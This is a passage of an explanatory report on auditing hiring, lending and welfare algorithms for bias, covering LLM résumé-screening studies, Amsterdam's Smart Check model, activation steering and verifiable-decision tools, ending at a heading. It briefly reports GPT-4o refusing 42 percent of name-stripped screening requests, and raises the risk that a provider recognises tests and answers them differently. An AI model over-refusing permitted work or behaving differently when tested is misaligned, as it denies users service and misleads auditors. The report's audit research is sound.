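Auditors often test whatever cases they can get. Pymetrics checked its hiring models on a balanced reference group of people who had already played its games, and the models later disadvantaged Black applicants for some real jobs. Gao and colleagues tested language models only on entry-level jobs. Karvonen and Marks started with 120 real information technology résumés and dropped the nine longest to save computer memory. That was reasonable for their experiment, but an employer whose applicants send long résumés would need to test those too.

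Another problem with invented cases is that their author chooses the wording. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) reports that when résumés were reworded without changing the competence they described, even the models that were best at picking stronger candidates reversed a large fraction of their decisions. If two groups tend to write their résumés differently, that sensitivity could disadvantage one of them, and a test that gives both groups the same text would miss it. The study covered only models with downloadable weights, so commercial screening products may behave differently. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, also warn that test inputs built by rules of thumb can give misleading results.

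A provider that can recognise a test could answer it differently from ordinary cases. *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs* (2026) raises this risk for human employers who detect a résumé audit.

### Simple and realistic prompts

An employer's instructions to a language model usually contain much more than a researcher's test prompt. Karvonen and Marks measured the effect of this difference. They adapted two existing tests, one with 116 short scenarios and the other with résumés from information technology, varying only the signals of race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against discrimination. With these simple prompts, four open-source models showed racial gaps in interview rates of about two percentage points or less, which agreed with earlier studies.

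The researchers then added the employer's name and location, and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, employer and instruction.

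Other changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it returned when they were also instructed to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Four instructions, two answer formats, three employers and an optional selectivity rule already make 48 possible prompts, and finding no gap with one of them is little evidence about the other 47.

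Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity was responsible, but removing it made little difference. Gaps also appeared when the résumés had no names but listed membership of a historically Black college's alumni group. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, but neither attribute appeared in its reasoning.

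Reweighting could not have corrected the simple test, because none of its cases included an employer's details. The auditor has to obtain the employer's actual prompt, or at least test many plausible ones. Even the study's realistic prompts usually lacked a detailed job description, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The study shows that a model that appears unbiased in a simple test may still be biased in actual use, but an auditor cannot use its results to predict how far off the simple test will be for a particular employer.

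In a follow-up, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) extended part of this work to Japan. They converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs in finance and healthcare. Female names raised the average score by 0.16 points, and the effect was statistically significant in four of the models. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's name and gender made no meaningful difference overall.

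Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but GPT-4o refused 42 percent of the requests without names, apparently because the replacement text triggered its safety filter. An employer who adopts a remedy therefore needs to retest the whole system with the remedy in place. Hoffstedde and colleagues did not compare simple prompts with detailed ones, so their study supports the earlier finding about weak instructions but does not test the effect of adding an employer's details.

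### Borderline cases

A small bias changes decisions only for people close to the cut-off. Suppose a program deducts two points from everyone in one group and accepts anyone who scores 70 or more. Because of the deduction, it rejects people in that group who would otherwise have scored at least 70 but less than 72. If 2 percent of the test cases fall in that range but 10 percent of real applicants do, auditors will measure a gap of 2 percentage points when the real gap is 10.

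A demanding employer can create the opposite problem for an auditor, in which the model rejects nearly every test candidate. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost all candidates under the top-10-percent rule, so Karvonen and Marks had to use an older model for that part of their experiment.

Close calls can also reveal biases that don't show up in clear cases. Castleman (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, asked language models to rank candidates, including some who were equally qualified. The models did not reliably decline to choose between equals, and they selected demographic groups at different rates. An auditor should therefore use her pilot to find the cut-off, test extra cases near it, and then weight the results so that those cases count in proportion to how often they really occur.

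### People and decisions outside the algorithm

Some of the people affected never appear in the system's records. Suppose 200 men and 200 women are equally suited to a job, but the wording of the advertisement deters half the women from applying. The software selects 100 of the 200 men and 50 of the 100 women who apply. The impact ratio among applicants is 1.0, although half of the suitable men and only a quarter of the suitable women were selected. The same can happen if an advertising platform never shows the job to some of the women. An auditor can look for missing people by comparing applicants with the local workforce, but a shortfall alone is not enough to identify its cause.

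Disparities in decisions before and after the algorithm can also compound. If a hiring process has three stages and each has an impact ratio of 0.9, every stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the whole process has a ratio of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and fails.

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, examined a complete recruitment process at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service. Its analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search for candidates on the commercial platform TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results. The employer makes the final choice. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings between 2017 and 2022.

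Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the gaps were larger on the shortlists for better jobs.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
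| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Comparing successive stages helps locate a gap. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. But Galdón-Clavell could not separate the software's effect from the analysts'. Barcelona Activa kept no record of the analysts' search terms or their reasons for rejecting candidates, and the vendor did not disclose how its platform ranked people. The data also omitted candidates' qualifications and experience, so some of the gaps may reflect differences between candidates.

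The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. Older people may not have registered, the analysts may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them from the dataset. An audit that compared only the age groups in the records would have missed the absence of older people.

### Which cases matter for policy

The salary figures from Barcelona show why an auditor should not base the result mainly on the most common cases. A regulator who cares about women's access to secure, well-paid work would learn more from the full-time vacancies than from an average over all vacancies.

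Suppose a benefits office handles 9,000 renewals and 1,000 new claims from one group of honest claimants. Its software wrongly flags them more often than it flags comparable people in other groups, by 1 percentage point for renewals and 5 points for new claims. That means 90 extra wrongful flags among renewals and 50 among new claims. Payments continue while officials check a renewal, but a flagged new claimant waits six weeks for any money. All 300 extra weeks without income therefore fall on new claimants, even though most of the extra flags are on renewals.

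A random sample of this group would contain nine renewals for every new claim. If the software wrongly flags 15 percent of the group's new claims and 10 percent of other groups' new claims, the auditor needs about 680 new claims per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. Getting that many through random sampling would take about 6,800 cases per group, so sampling new claims directly requires far fewer cases.

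She should then report each kind of case separately, with its share of the population and the consequences of a mistake. She could combine the results into one figure weighted by harm, but choosing the weights would require a political judgment about how much worse one harm is than another. Officials and the people affected can debate that judgment only if they can see the separate results.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

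Amsterdam tested its model for bias, corrected it and tested it again, and the results still changed when the city used it on new applicants. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019 to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, which could lead to requests for bank records or a home visit. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

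The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and excluded sex, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that analysed the model, found that more than half of these cases had merited investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people.

To test the first version, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators check the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city's caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

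Lighthouse Reports published these results for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose the third measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. But the measure depends on the share of applicants who merit investigation, which the table implies was 47 percent of the Dutch and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data. If only 7 percent of each group had merited it and the error rates in the last row had stayed the same, the model would have wrongly flagged 24 percent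 of Dutch and 41 percent of non-Dutch applicants, making non-Dutch applicants 70 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting its training data. This changes the model, whereas reweighting an audit's results changes only the estimate. Among applicants who merited investigation, the city gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. It did the reverse among applicants who did not. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both nationality groups.

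In *Researchworthiness*, its public Algorithm Register entry for the model, the city said that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still contained that claim after an update in September 2025, although the pilot had contradicted it two years earlier.

The pilot ran in mid-2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also sent more people for investigation than the old process, and was hardly any better at finding applications that merited it. In November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the project.

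Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess of flags to a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants, because the training data contained many more cases that merited investigation. Raising the threshold could have fixed the excess, but the low threshold does not explain the reversal. A smaller share of applicants who merited investigation does not readily explain it either, because in the calculation above that change increased the bias against non-Dutch applicants.

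Chance may have contributed to the gap between women and men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men, a rate 22 percent higher for women would be 18.3 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The applicants may also have changed since 2021 and 2022. The city also acknowledged that its staff's judgments about what merited investigation were partly subjective.

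Before the pilot began, the reweighting that corrected one bias had also worsened another. Parents who cared for children full-time were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and the difference grew. The city had not checked for this bias. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting can shift errors onto smaller groups in which the trait is more common. It also notes that reweighting can correct a real harm if the records undercount one group's cases, so the results are a reason to check other groups rather than to abandon the technique.

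Accounts of the pilot disagree about the role people played. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports states that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could not compare the two. According to the Algorithm Register, after an application was flagged, one employee checked whether it deserved investigation, a second investigated it and a third made the final decision. The first employee may therefore have dismissed some wrongful flags. To measure the harm to applicants, an auditor would need the results of all three steps.

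Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests and gave them only the totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The journalists found no sign that anyone had altered the figures, which largely matched the city's internal reports.

### How long an audit stays valid

Amsterdam's results changed from one set of applicants to the next. Every audit describes a system at a particular time, and it can go out of date in several ways.

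The provider may update the model. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. An employer who kept the same prompt but switched to each newer model could have had three different audit results in three years.

The people applying may also change, which statisticians call *drift*. In the example at the start of this section, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 once type A applications make up less than about 45 percent of the total, even if the software stays the same. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 points in 2017 to 1.3 points in 2022, although there is no record of retraining or deliberate correction. Overall shortlisting rates also fell by half, from about 18 to 9 percent, which alone would have cut the gap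 to roughly 3 points. Something else must have reduced it further, but Galdón-Clavell could not determine what.

Personalisation makes a single result harder to interpret. If a ranking tool learns from each recruiter's past choices, two recruiters can get different rankings of the same candidates on the same day. The auditor then has to sample recruiters as well as candidates, and a test from a new account may produce rankings that no experienced recruiter would see.

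An audit report should therefore give the dates of the tests, the model version, the prompt, the threshold and the mix of cases. The auditor should repeat the audit when:

- the provider changes the model, or the organisation changes the prompt, the threshold or the input data;
- the organisation starts using the system for a different job, region or group of people;
- the mix of cases moves far enough that reweighting the old results would change the conclusion;
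- reviewers start handling the system's recommendations differently;
- complaints or routine figures suggest a new disparity.

She also needs a regular audit schedule, because providers do not always announce updates. Sending the same test cases every month is an inexpensive check. If the decisions change more often than they did between identical runs on the same day, someone has probably changed the system. This check cannot detect a change in the applicants, so the organisation should also track the mix of cases and the selection rates in its own records. The right interval between audits depends on how many people could be harmed in that time. A system that decides 10,000 cases a month will decide 120,000 between annual audits.

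Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. She works for Eticas, which audits algorithms and could benefit from the recommendation, but the changes in Barcelona support it. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release, with a deadline of December 2027. However, much of the necessary data belongs to the employers and agencies that use the systems, so providers will need their cooperation.

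Amsterdam's executive accepted a similar recommendation in October 2023, shortly before the city ended Smart Check. In a letter to the regional audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023), the executive agreed to evaluate its algorithms periodically and to specify which bias tests staff must run, when to run them, and who is responsible for them.

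## What more access to the system adds

An auditor who compares only inputs and outputs often can't tell what caused a gap, as happened when the bias in Amsterdam's fraud model changed direction. She also can't be sure how the system treats inputs she did not test, or whether the organisation could have used a fairer model that worked as well. More access to the system can help with all three problems, but each requires a different kind of access.

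### Which access answers which question

| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | How the system has treated real people, and at which stage a gap appears | Why the gap appears |
| Training data | Whether a group is scarce, or past decisions have biased the examples | How the finished model behaves |
| Documentation | What the developers meant the system to predict, and which tests they ran | Whether the description is accurate |
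| Source code | Written rules and thresholds, and how the parts fit together | Any rule the model learned from data |
| Model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Which internal signals affect a decision | Whether real applications produce those signals |
| Staff | Why someone chose a target or overruled a score | Whether their memory is reliable |

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), Cen and Alur warn against judging a system by its training data alone, because developers can build very different models from the same data. If the data describe 9,000 men and 300 women, an auditor has good reason to test closely how the model treats women, but she does not yet know whether it treats them worse.

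Knowing how a system's parts connect can help an auditor find the cause of a disparity. Suppose a hiring system sorts applicants into job categories, scores the applicants in each category with a different model and rejects everyone below a threshold. If women are rejected at a higher rate than men, the auditor can run the same applications through each part separately and see whether the gap begins with the sorting or the scoring.

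Even a little extra access can help. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *grey-box access* for limited information about a system's workings, such as the probabilities behind its answers. A model might accept the same application under two names, but with a probability of 0.95 under one and 0.55 under the other. An auditor who sees only the two acceptances would miss this difference, which could decide the outcome for a slightly weaker applicant.

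### Finding a protected attribute inside a language model

A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and passes them through a series of layers before it answers. Cyberey and colleagues change these numbers to make a model treat an applicant as more feminine or more masculine, without altering a word of the application. This technique is called *activation steering*. To audit a model that rates loan applicants as good or bad credit risks, they follow these steps:

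1. Collect sentences that suggest a woman or a man to different degrees, through stereotyped traits as well as pronouns. The researchers used sentences that ChatGPT had generated.
2. Run the sentences through the model. Record the activations at each layer, and measure how strongly the model associates each sentence with one sex rather than the other.
3. Subtract the average activations of neutral sentences. Then average the results for each sex, giving more weight to sentences with a stronger signal. The difference between the two averages is the *steering vector*, a direction that represents sex inside the model.
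4. Use a separate set of sentences to choose the best layer, and scale the vector so that −1 and +1 mark the ends of the model's normal range from masculine to feminine.
5. Run the loan applications with the applicant's sex given as "unknown". At the chosen layer, remove any remaining signal of sex and add a chosen amount of the steering vector.
6. Repeat this for 11 amounts from −1 to +1, and record the probability of a "bad" rating each time. The slope of the line through the results is the model's *sensitivity* to sex.

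The calculation in step 5 is:

new activations = (h − ρu) + λv

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector, u is v scaled to length 1, and λ is the amount of steering. The number ρ measures how far the application lies from the neutral point in the direction of u.

Suppose a model had only two activations, the first representing sex and the second everything else. An application produces (0.7, 2.0), and the neutral value for sex is 0.2, so ρ is 0.5. Subtracting ρ from the first activation gives (0.2, 2.0). If v is (1, 0), steering from there by 0.4 towards the feminine end gives (0.6, 2.0), leaving the second activation unchanged. Real models have thousands of activations at each layer, and no single one represents sex, so the researchers have to find the direction from examples.

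### What steering found

Cyberey and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 loan applicants from a German dataset. The table compares steering with two black-box tests, one that changed the stated sex and another that used first names instead. A negative number means the model was less likely to rate women as bad risks than men. The black-box figures are gaps in percentage points, and the steering figures are slopes in percentage points per unit of steering.

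| Model | Stated sex | Names given to only one sex | Steering | Steering with a vector from other texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.7 | −4.3 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.2 | −2.9 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.1 | −1.8 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

An auditor who changed only the stated sex would have found almost no bias in Llama-3.1 and a small bias against women in Fin-Llama3. Steering suggested that both models favoured women, as did the test with names. On simulated college admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so steering does not always find bias.

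The tests with names support the steering result, but they also show that a better black-box test could have found the same bias. The size of the effect also depended on how strongly the names were associated with one sex. When the researchers included every name whose bearers were at least 90 percent one sex, Llama-3.1's gap shrank from 4.3 points to 1.3.

The most striking result came from Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts. The researchers gave it something a defendant had said, with no other evidence, and had it choose between conviction and acquittal. Speech in African American dialect raised the conviction rate by about 3 points compared with equivalent standard English. Steering towards the Black end of the racial direction gave a slope of about 20, but a steering vector derived from a different set of texts gave a slope of less than 5. When the researchers stated the speaker's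 race, the model convicted Black speakers about 15 points less often than white ones. An auditor can therefore get very different answers by changing the texts used to derive the vector, just as she can by changing the names in a matched test.

A steering vector may also represent more than the protected attribute. The vector that gave Saul-7B its slope of 20 came from differences in dialect, which can signal social class or informality as well as race. In the credit test, the researchers checked whether steering changed the influence of other details, such as credit history. Steering changed the influence of the most important details by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 when they added names. This is reassuring about the details listed in the application, which did not include class.

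The method assumes that the model represents sex or race along a straight line, but some concepts may need several dimensions. Steering can create activations that no real application would produce. A slope of 5 is therefore not evidence that women and men receive ratings 5 points apart, and it does not show which words in an application affect the decision. The tests used simulated tasks and fairly small models with public weights. An auditor should treat a high sensitivity as a reason to look for realistic applications that produce the same effect.

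### Systems designed to be checked

Kroll and colleagues want organisations to build evidence into a system before they use it. Their first goal is *procedural regularity*, meaning that an organisation applies the same rule to everyone and did not design the rule to disadvantage a particular person. They describe tools that can demonstrate this even when the rule must stay secret, as it might when a tax agency chooses whom to audit.

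*Software verification* uses mathematical logic to prove that a program has a certain property for every input. A developer could prove, for example, that a screening program never uses the field for sex. Airbus has used verification for aircraft software, and researchers have verified the core of an operating system. The proof establishes only that the program meets its specification. If the specification requires rejecting everyone with a long employment gap, a program that does so can pass verification even if it excludes many women.

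To make a *cryptographic commitment*, an organisation puts its program through a calculation that produces a short code and a secret key, then publishes the code, which reveals nothing about the program. If a court later orders the organisation to hand over the program and the key, anyone can check that they match the published code. Finding a different program that also matches is practically impossible, so the organisation cannot replace a discriminatory rule with a neutral one after someone sues.

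Commitments could also help an auditor check that she has tested the version in use. Kroll and colleagues report that election officials have often used updated voting software instead of the version regulators had certified. But an organisation can still refuse to open a commitment or claim to have lost the key. A court could then assume the worst, but it would not know what the rule was.

A *zero-knowledge proof* reduces this problem by proving a statement about hidden information without revealing it. An employer could use one as follows:

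1. Before anyone applies, publish a commitment to the screening rule.
2. For each applicant, publish a commitment to the application and another to the decision.
3. Publish a proof that applying the committed rule to the committed application gives the committed decision.
4. Let applicants check their proofs and confirm that everyone's proof refers to the same rule.

The employer could also prove that each decision would have been the same if the applicant's sex had been different. This would be a matched test on every real applicant, and the employer would not have to show anyone the program or the applications. Like other matched tests, it would miss a disadvantage that works through a proxy, such as employment gaps.

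Decisions that involve chance need another safeguard. An employer could run a language model several times and keep the answer it prefers, and each answer would be a genuine output of the model. To prevent this, the system can generate all its random choices from one starting number, called a *seed*, so that an auditor can replay the decision. The employer must not control the seed, so Kroll and colleagues suggest combining numbers from several sources, including one that the applicant chooses.

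| Tool | What it can prove | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification | The program always has a stated property | The property is enough to make it fair or lawful |
| Commitment | The organisation fixed its rule by a certain date | It applied the rule |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed rule produced each decision | The rule is fair, or the information about the applicant is true |
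| Verifiable seed | Nobody picked a favourable random result | Chance was an appropriate way to decide |

None of these tools covers a recruiter who ignores the program's recommendation. Kroll and colleagues also acknowledge that full verification takes substantial resources and that some of their methods are too inefficient for certain uses. A short scoring rule is much easier to verify than a language model, which performs billions of calculations to produce each word.

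### Was a fairer model available?

At the third step of a US disparate impact case, the applicant must show there is an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. Such an alternative often exists for algorithms because many models can be equally accurate but make different decisions about individuals, which is called *model multiplicity*.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for loans, and 50 in each group would repay.

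| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good borrowers approved | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Bad borrowers approved | 20 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Total approved | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 |

Both models classify 160 of the 200 people correctly. Each approves 20 bad borrowers and rejects 20 good ones, but the impact ratio is 0.43 for the first model and 1.0 for the second. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model than the one it started with.

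In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tested a simple way to search for a less discriminatory model. They trained many versions of a model on random samples of the same data, took 100 of these versions, and chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates between groups on a second set of data. They then measured its performance on a third set that they hadn't used to train or choose it.

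On census data used to predict who earns more than $50,000, the search reduced the gap for all three types of model tested. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the gap was about 1 percentage point smaller than the average among the 100 versions, and the model also became slightly more useful for identifying high earners. For a single decision tree, the gap shrank by 4.5 points with no significant loss of usefulness. For logistic regression, a simpler scoring method, it shrank by 1.7 points, but the model became significantly less useful. On a much smaller set of German credit data, where the gap was already small, the search produced no significant improvement.

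The third set of data matters because it is easy to invent a model that looks perfect in hindsight. A rule could approve everyone in a lender's old records who repaid, and everyone in its recent records. It would be perfectly accurate on the first set and have no gap on the second, but be useless for new applicants. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that can reasonably be expected to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller gap.

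A company that searches in good faith can still miss the fairest model. The random forest that the search selected had the smallest gap on the third set only 37 percent of the time. A court should therefore not assume bad faith because a company considered and rejected a model that later proved fairer. Finding the least discriminatory model can also require an impractical amount of computing, but Laufer and colleagues show that a company with full information about the population could efficiently find one that comes close.

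An outsider who can only query the lender's model cannot search for a less discriminatory alternative, because she also needs the training data, people's later outcomes and their protected attributes. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a more systematic method that uses such data and is designed to verify whether a fairer model exists.

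Some US lenders already search for fairer models. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. Most of those who described a search said their firms mainly removed one input at a time and retrained the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest among those within 1 to 2 percent of the best performance.

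People inside a firm often disagree about what counts as similar performance. One interviewee said that modellers treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy score as meaningful. Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent over time before they retrain it, yet reject changes that would reduce a disparity with a smaller loss. Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build their models, to avoid accusations of disparate treatment. One engineer said that modellers learned only that they had to change a model, and could not see the analysis they needed to work out how.

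### How much access to ask for

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor with only this access leaves most inputs untested, cannot study the parts of a system separately, and learns little about how to fix a problem. With white-box access, she can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, which finds failures much faster than guessing.

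Cen and Alur instead describe black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. The same training data and code can be consistent with many models, but a query produces evidence about the model under audit. The auditor can also use the same test on different vendors' systems, and repeat it after an update without learning how the new model works. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot reveal developers' intentions, and that some audits need more access.

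One way to decide when to grant more access is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor states the requirement, her starting presumption, the error rates she will tolerate, and her assumptions about the system. She can then work out whether the available evidence is enough. Suppose a company allows 500 queries and she wants to detect a difference between selection rates of 50 and 40 percent. With 250 cases per group, she would have only about a 60 percent chance of detecting it. She should therefore ask for more queries or a log of decisions, rather than source code, which would not solve that problem. If the requirement is that no applicant ever does worse because of a name, she has a reason to ask for the code or weights, because no practical number of queries could settle whether the system meets that requirement.

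The two positions are therefore compatible, and Cen and Alur give the more useful rule for deciding what to request. Much of the evidence that Casper and colleagues cite concerns deliberate attacks on image and language models, which is only indirectly relevant to a gap in hiring rates. Casper and colleagues' case is strongest for rare failures and for finding causes. Cen and Alur are too confident when they write that black-box results are guaranteed to match a system's behaviour in practice, because the employer may use a different prompt or threshold from the one tested, and a provider may recognise the test.

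### Secrets, privacy, cost and independence

Companies often object that access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do almost everything white-box access allows without taking a copy of the model. A developer could let auditors run their tools on its servers, or give them a mock model for preparing tests, which the developer then runs on the real one. Remote access has risks, because someone could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal data. For more sensitive work, auditors could visit a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements would also help, and auditors may pose less risk than employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire.

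Decision logs and training data contain information about applicants, who have not agreed to share it with an auditor. Releasing only totals, as Amsterdam did, protects the applicants, but outsiders then have to trust the organisation's data and calculations. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs could in principle reduce the need for that trust.

White-box audits also cost more. A black-box test requires little knowledge of how a model works, whereas a steering test requires specialists, computing power and a new vector for each model. A regulator with a small budget would usually do better to start with logs and matched tests, then pay for deeper access where the results leave an important question unanswered.

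Greater access can make an auditor more dependent on the company that grants it. A tester who submits applications from outside doesn't need the company's cooperation, but one who needs access to its model weights and staff may worry about losing that access if she publishes bad results. The pymetrics auditors protected themselves by getting paid in advance and securing the right to publish. US bank regulators are in a stronger position because the law lets them inspect lenders routinely, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints.

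Lenders' staff told Black and colleagues that these examinations did more than the threat of lawsuits to make their firms test for discrimination. But one engineer said that firms generally tested only for race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that, even though the law covers other attributes. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one of those regulators, has since removed disparate impact from its main credit discrimination regulation, though courts have consistently found that the underlying statute covers it. Internal teams have the fullest access, but several interviewees said that executives could reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk.

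## Judging an audit report and acting on it

Most people who have to act on an audit did not carry it out. A personnel manager, regulator or judge receives a report of a few pages, with an impact ratio near the top, and has to decide how much the report proves about a particular system.

### Questions for any report

A reader can put the following questions to any audit report, in this order.

1. Which system and version did the auditor test? A product name is not enough without a version number, the settings or prompt, and the dates.
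2. Which decision do the figures describe? If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, it learns little from the share of each group in the top half.
3. Whose data did the auditor use? The organisation's own records are the best evidence about how it treats real people.
4. Which population do the cases represent? The reader should compare the period, the place and the kinds of job with those the system handles now.
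5. Which measure did the auditor use, and did she choose it before seeing the results?
6. How many cases were there in each group? The reader needs counts as well as percentages and, if the auditor found no gap, the smallest one she could have detected.
7. What did she pool? Combining jobs, employers, years or versions can hide a gap in any one of them.
8. Who paid, and who could change the text? A fee paid in advance and a right to publish are good signs. An auditor who hopes to sell the same client another audit next year has a reason to be lenient.
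9. What did she leave out? Common omissions are people with no recorded race or sex, small groups, and attributes such as age and disability.

If the auditor tested the wrong version of the algorithm or measured the wrong decision, the reader can stop evaluating the report, because a larger sample would not fix either mistake.

### A report with a reassuring ratio

Suppose a hotel chain posts this summary on its website:

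> An independent auditor tested version 4.2 of our screening software on 10,000 real applications that 20 employers received in 2025. The software rated 3,600 of 6,000 white applicants and 1,080 of 2,000 Black applicants as "strong" or "possible". The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90. Another 2,000 applicants did not state their race. The employers paid a fixed fee in advance. The auditor found no evidence of bias.

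Much of this is sound. The summary identifies the version and the year, and the cases are real. The impact ratio is a reasonable measure for hiring, and 2,000 Black applicants are enough to estimate it well. The fee did not depend on the result. The problems are the decision, the pooling and the people left out.

The auditor's arithmetic was correct, but she measured a decision that the hotel chain does not make, because the chain interviews only applicants whom the software rates as "strong". If 1,200 white and 240 Black applicants received that rating, the selection rates are 20 and 12 percent and the impact ratio is 0.60.

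Pooling also hides how the software treated the chain's own applicants. The chain supplied only 300 of the 10,000 applications: 200 from white applicants, 60 from Black applicants and 40 from people who did not state their race. Suppose the software rated 120 of the 200 white applicants and 24 of the 60 Black applicants as "strong" or "possible". The rates would be 60 and 40 percent, giving a ratio of 0.67 and a z-statistic of 2.7. The chain's results would fail both parts of the usual test for adverse impact, yet removing them from the pool would change the overall ratio only from 0.90 to 0.91.

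The last problem is the 2,000 applicants of unknown race. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, calculated how far such gaps in the data could change a result by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applicants + missing) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) ÷ (applicants + missing)

The rate for Black applicants in the example could be anywhere from 27 percent (1,080 ÷ 4,000) to 77 percent (3,080 ÷ 4,000). If the rate for white applicants stays at 60 percent, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.28.

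Those extremes are unlikely. It is more realistic to assume that a quarter of the 2,000 are Black, as among the applicants who stated their race. The ratio would then drop below 0.8 only if the software had favoured fewer than 120 of those 500 people, or 24 percent. That would be surprising, but the reader cannot check because the auditor did not publish the ratings of the 2,000. The chain should ask the vendor for those ratings, and for its own applicants' results at its own cut-off.

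### New York City's compulsory audits

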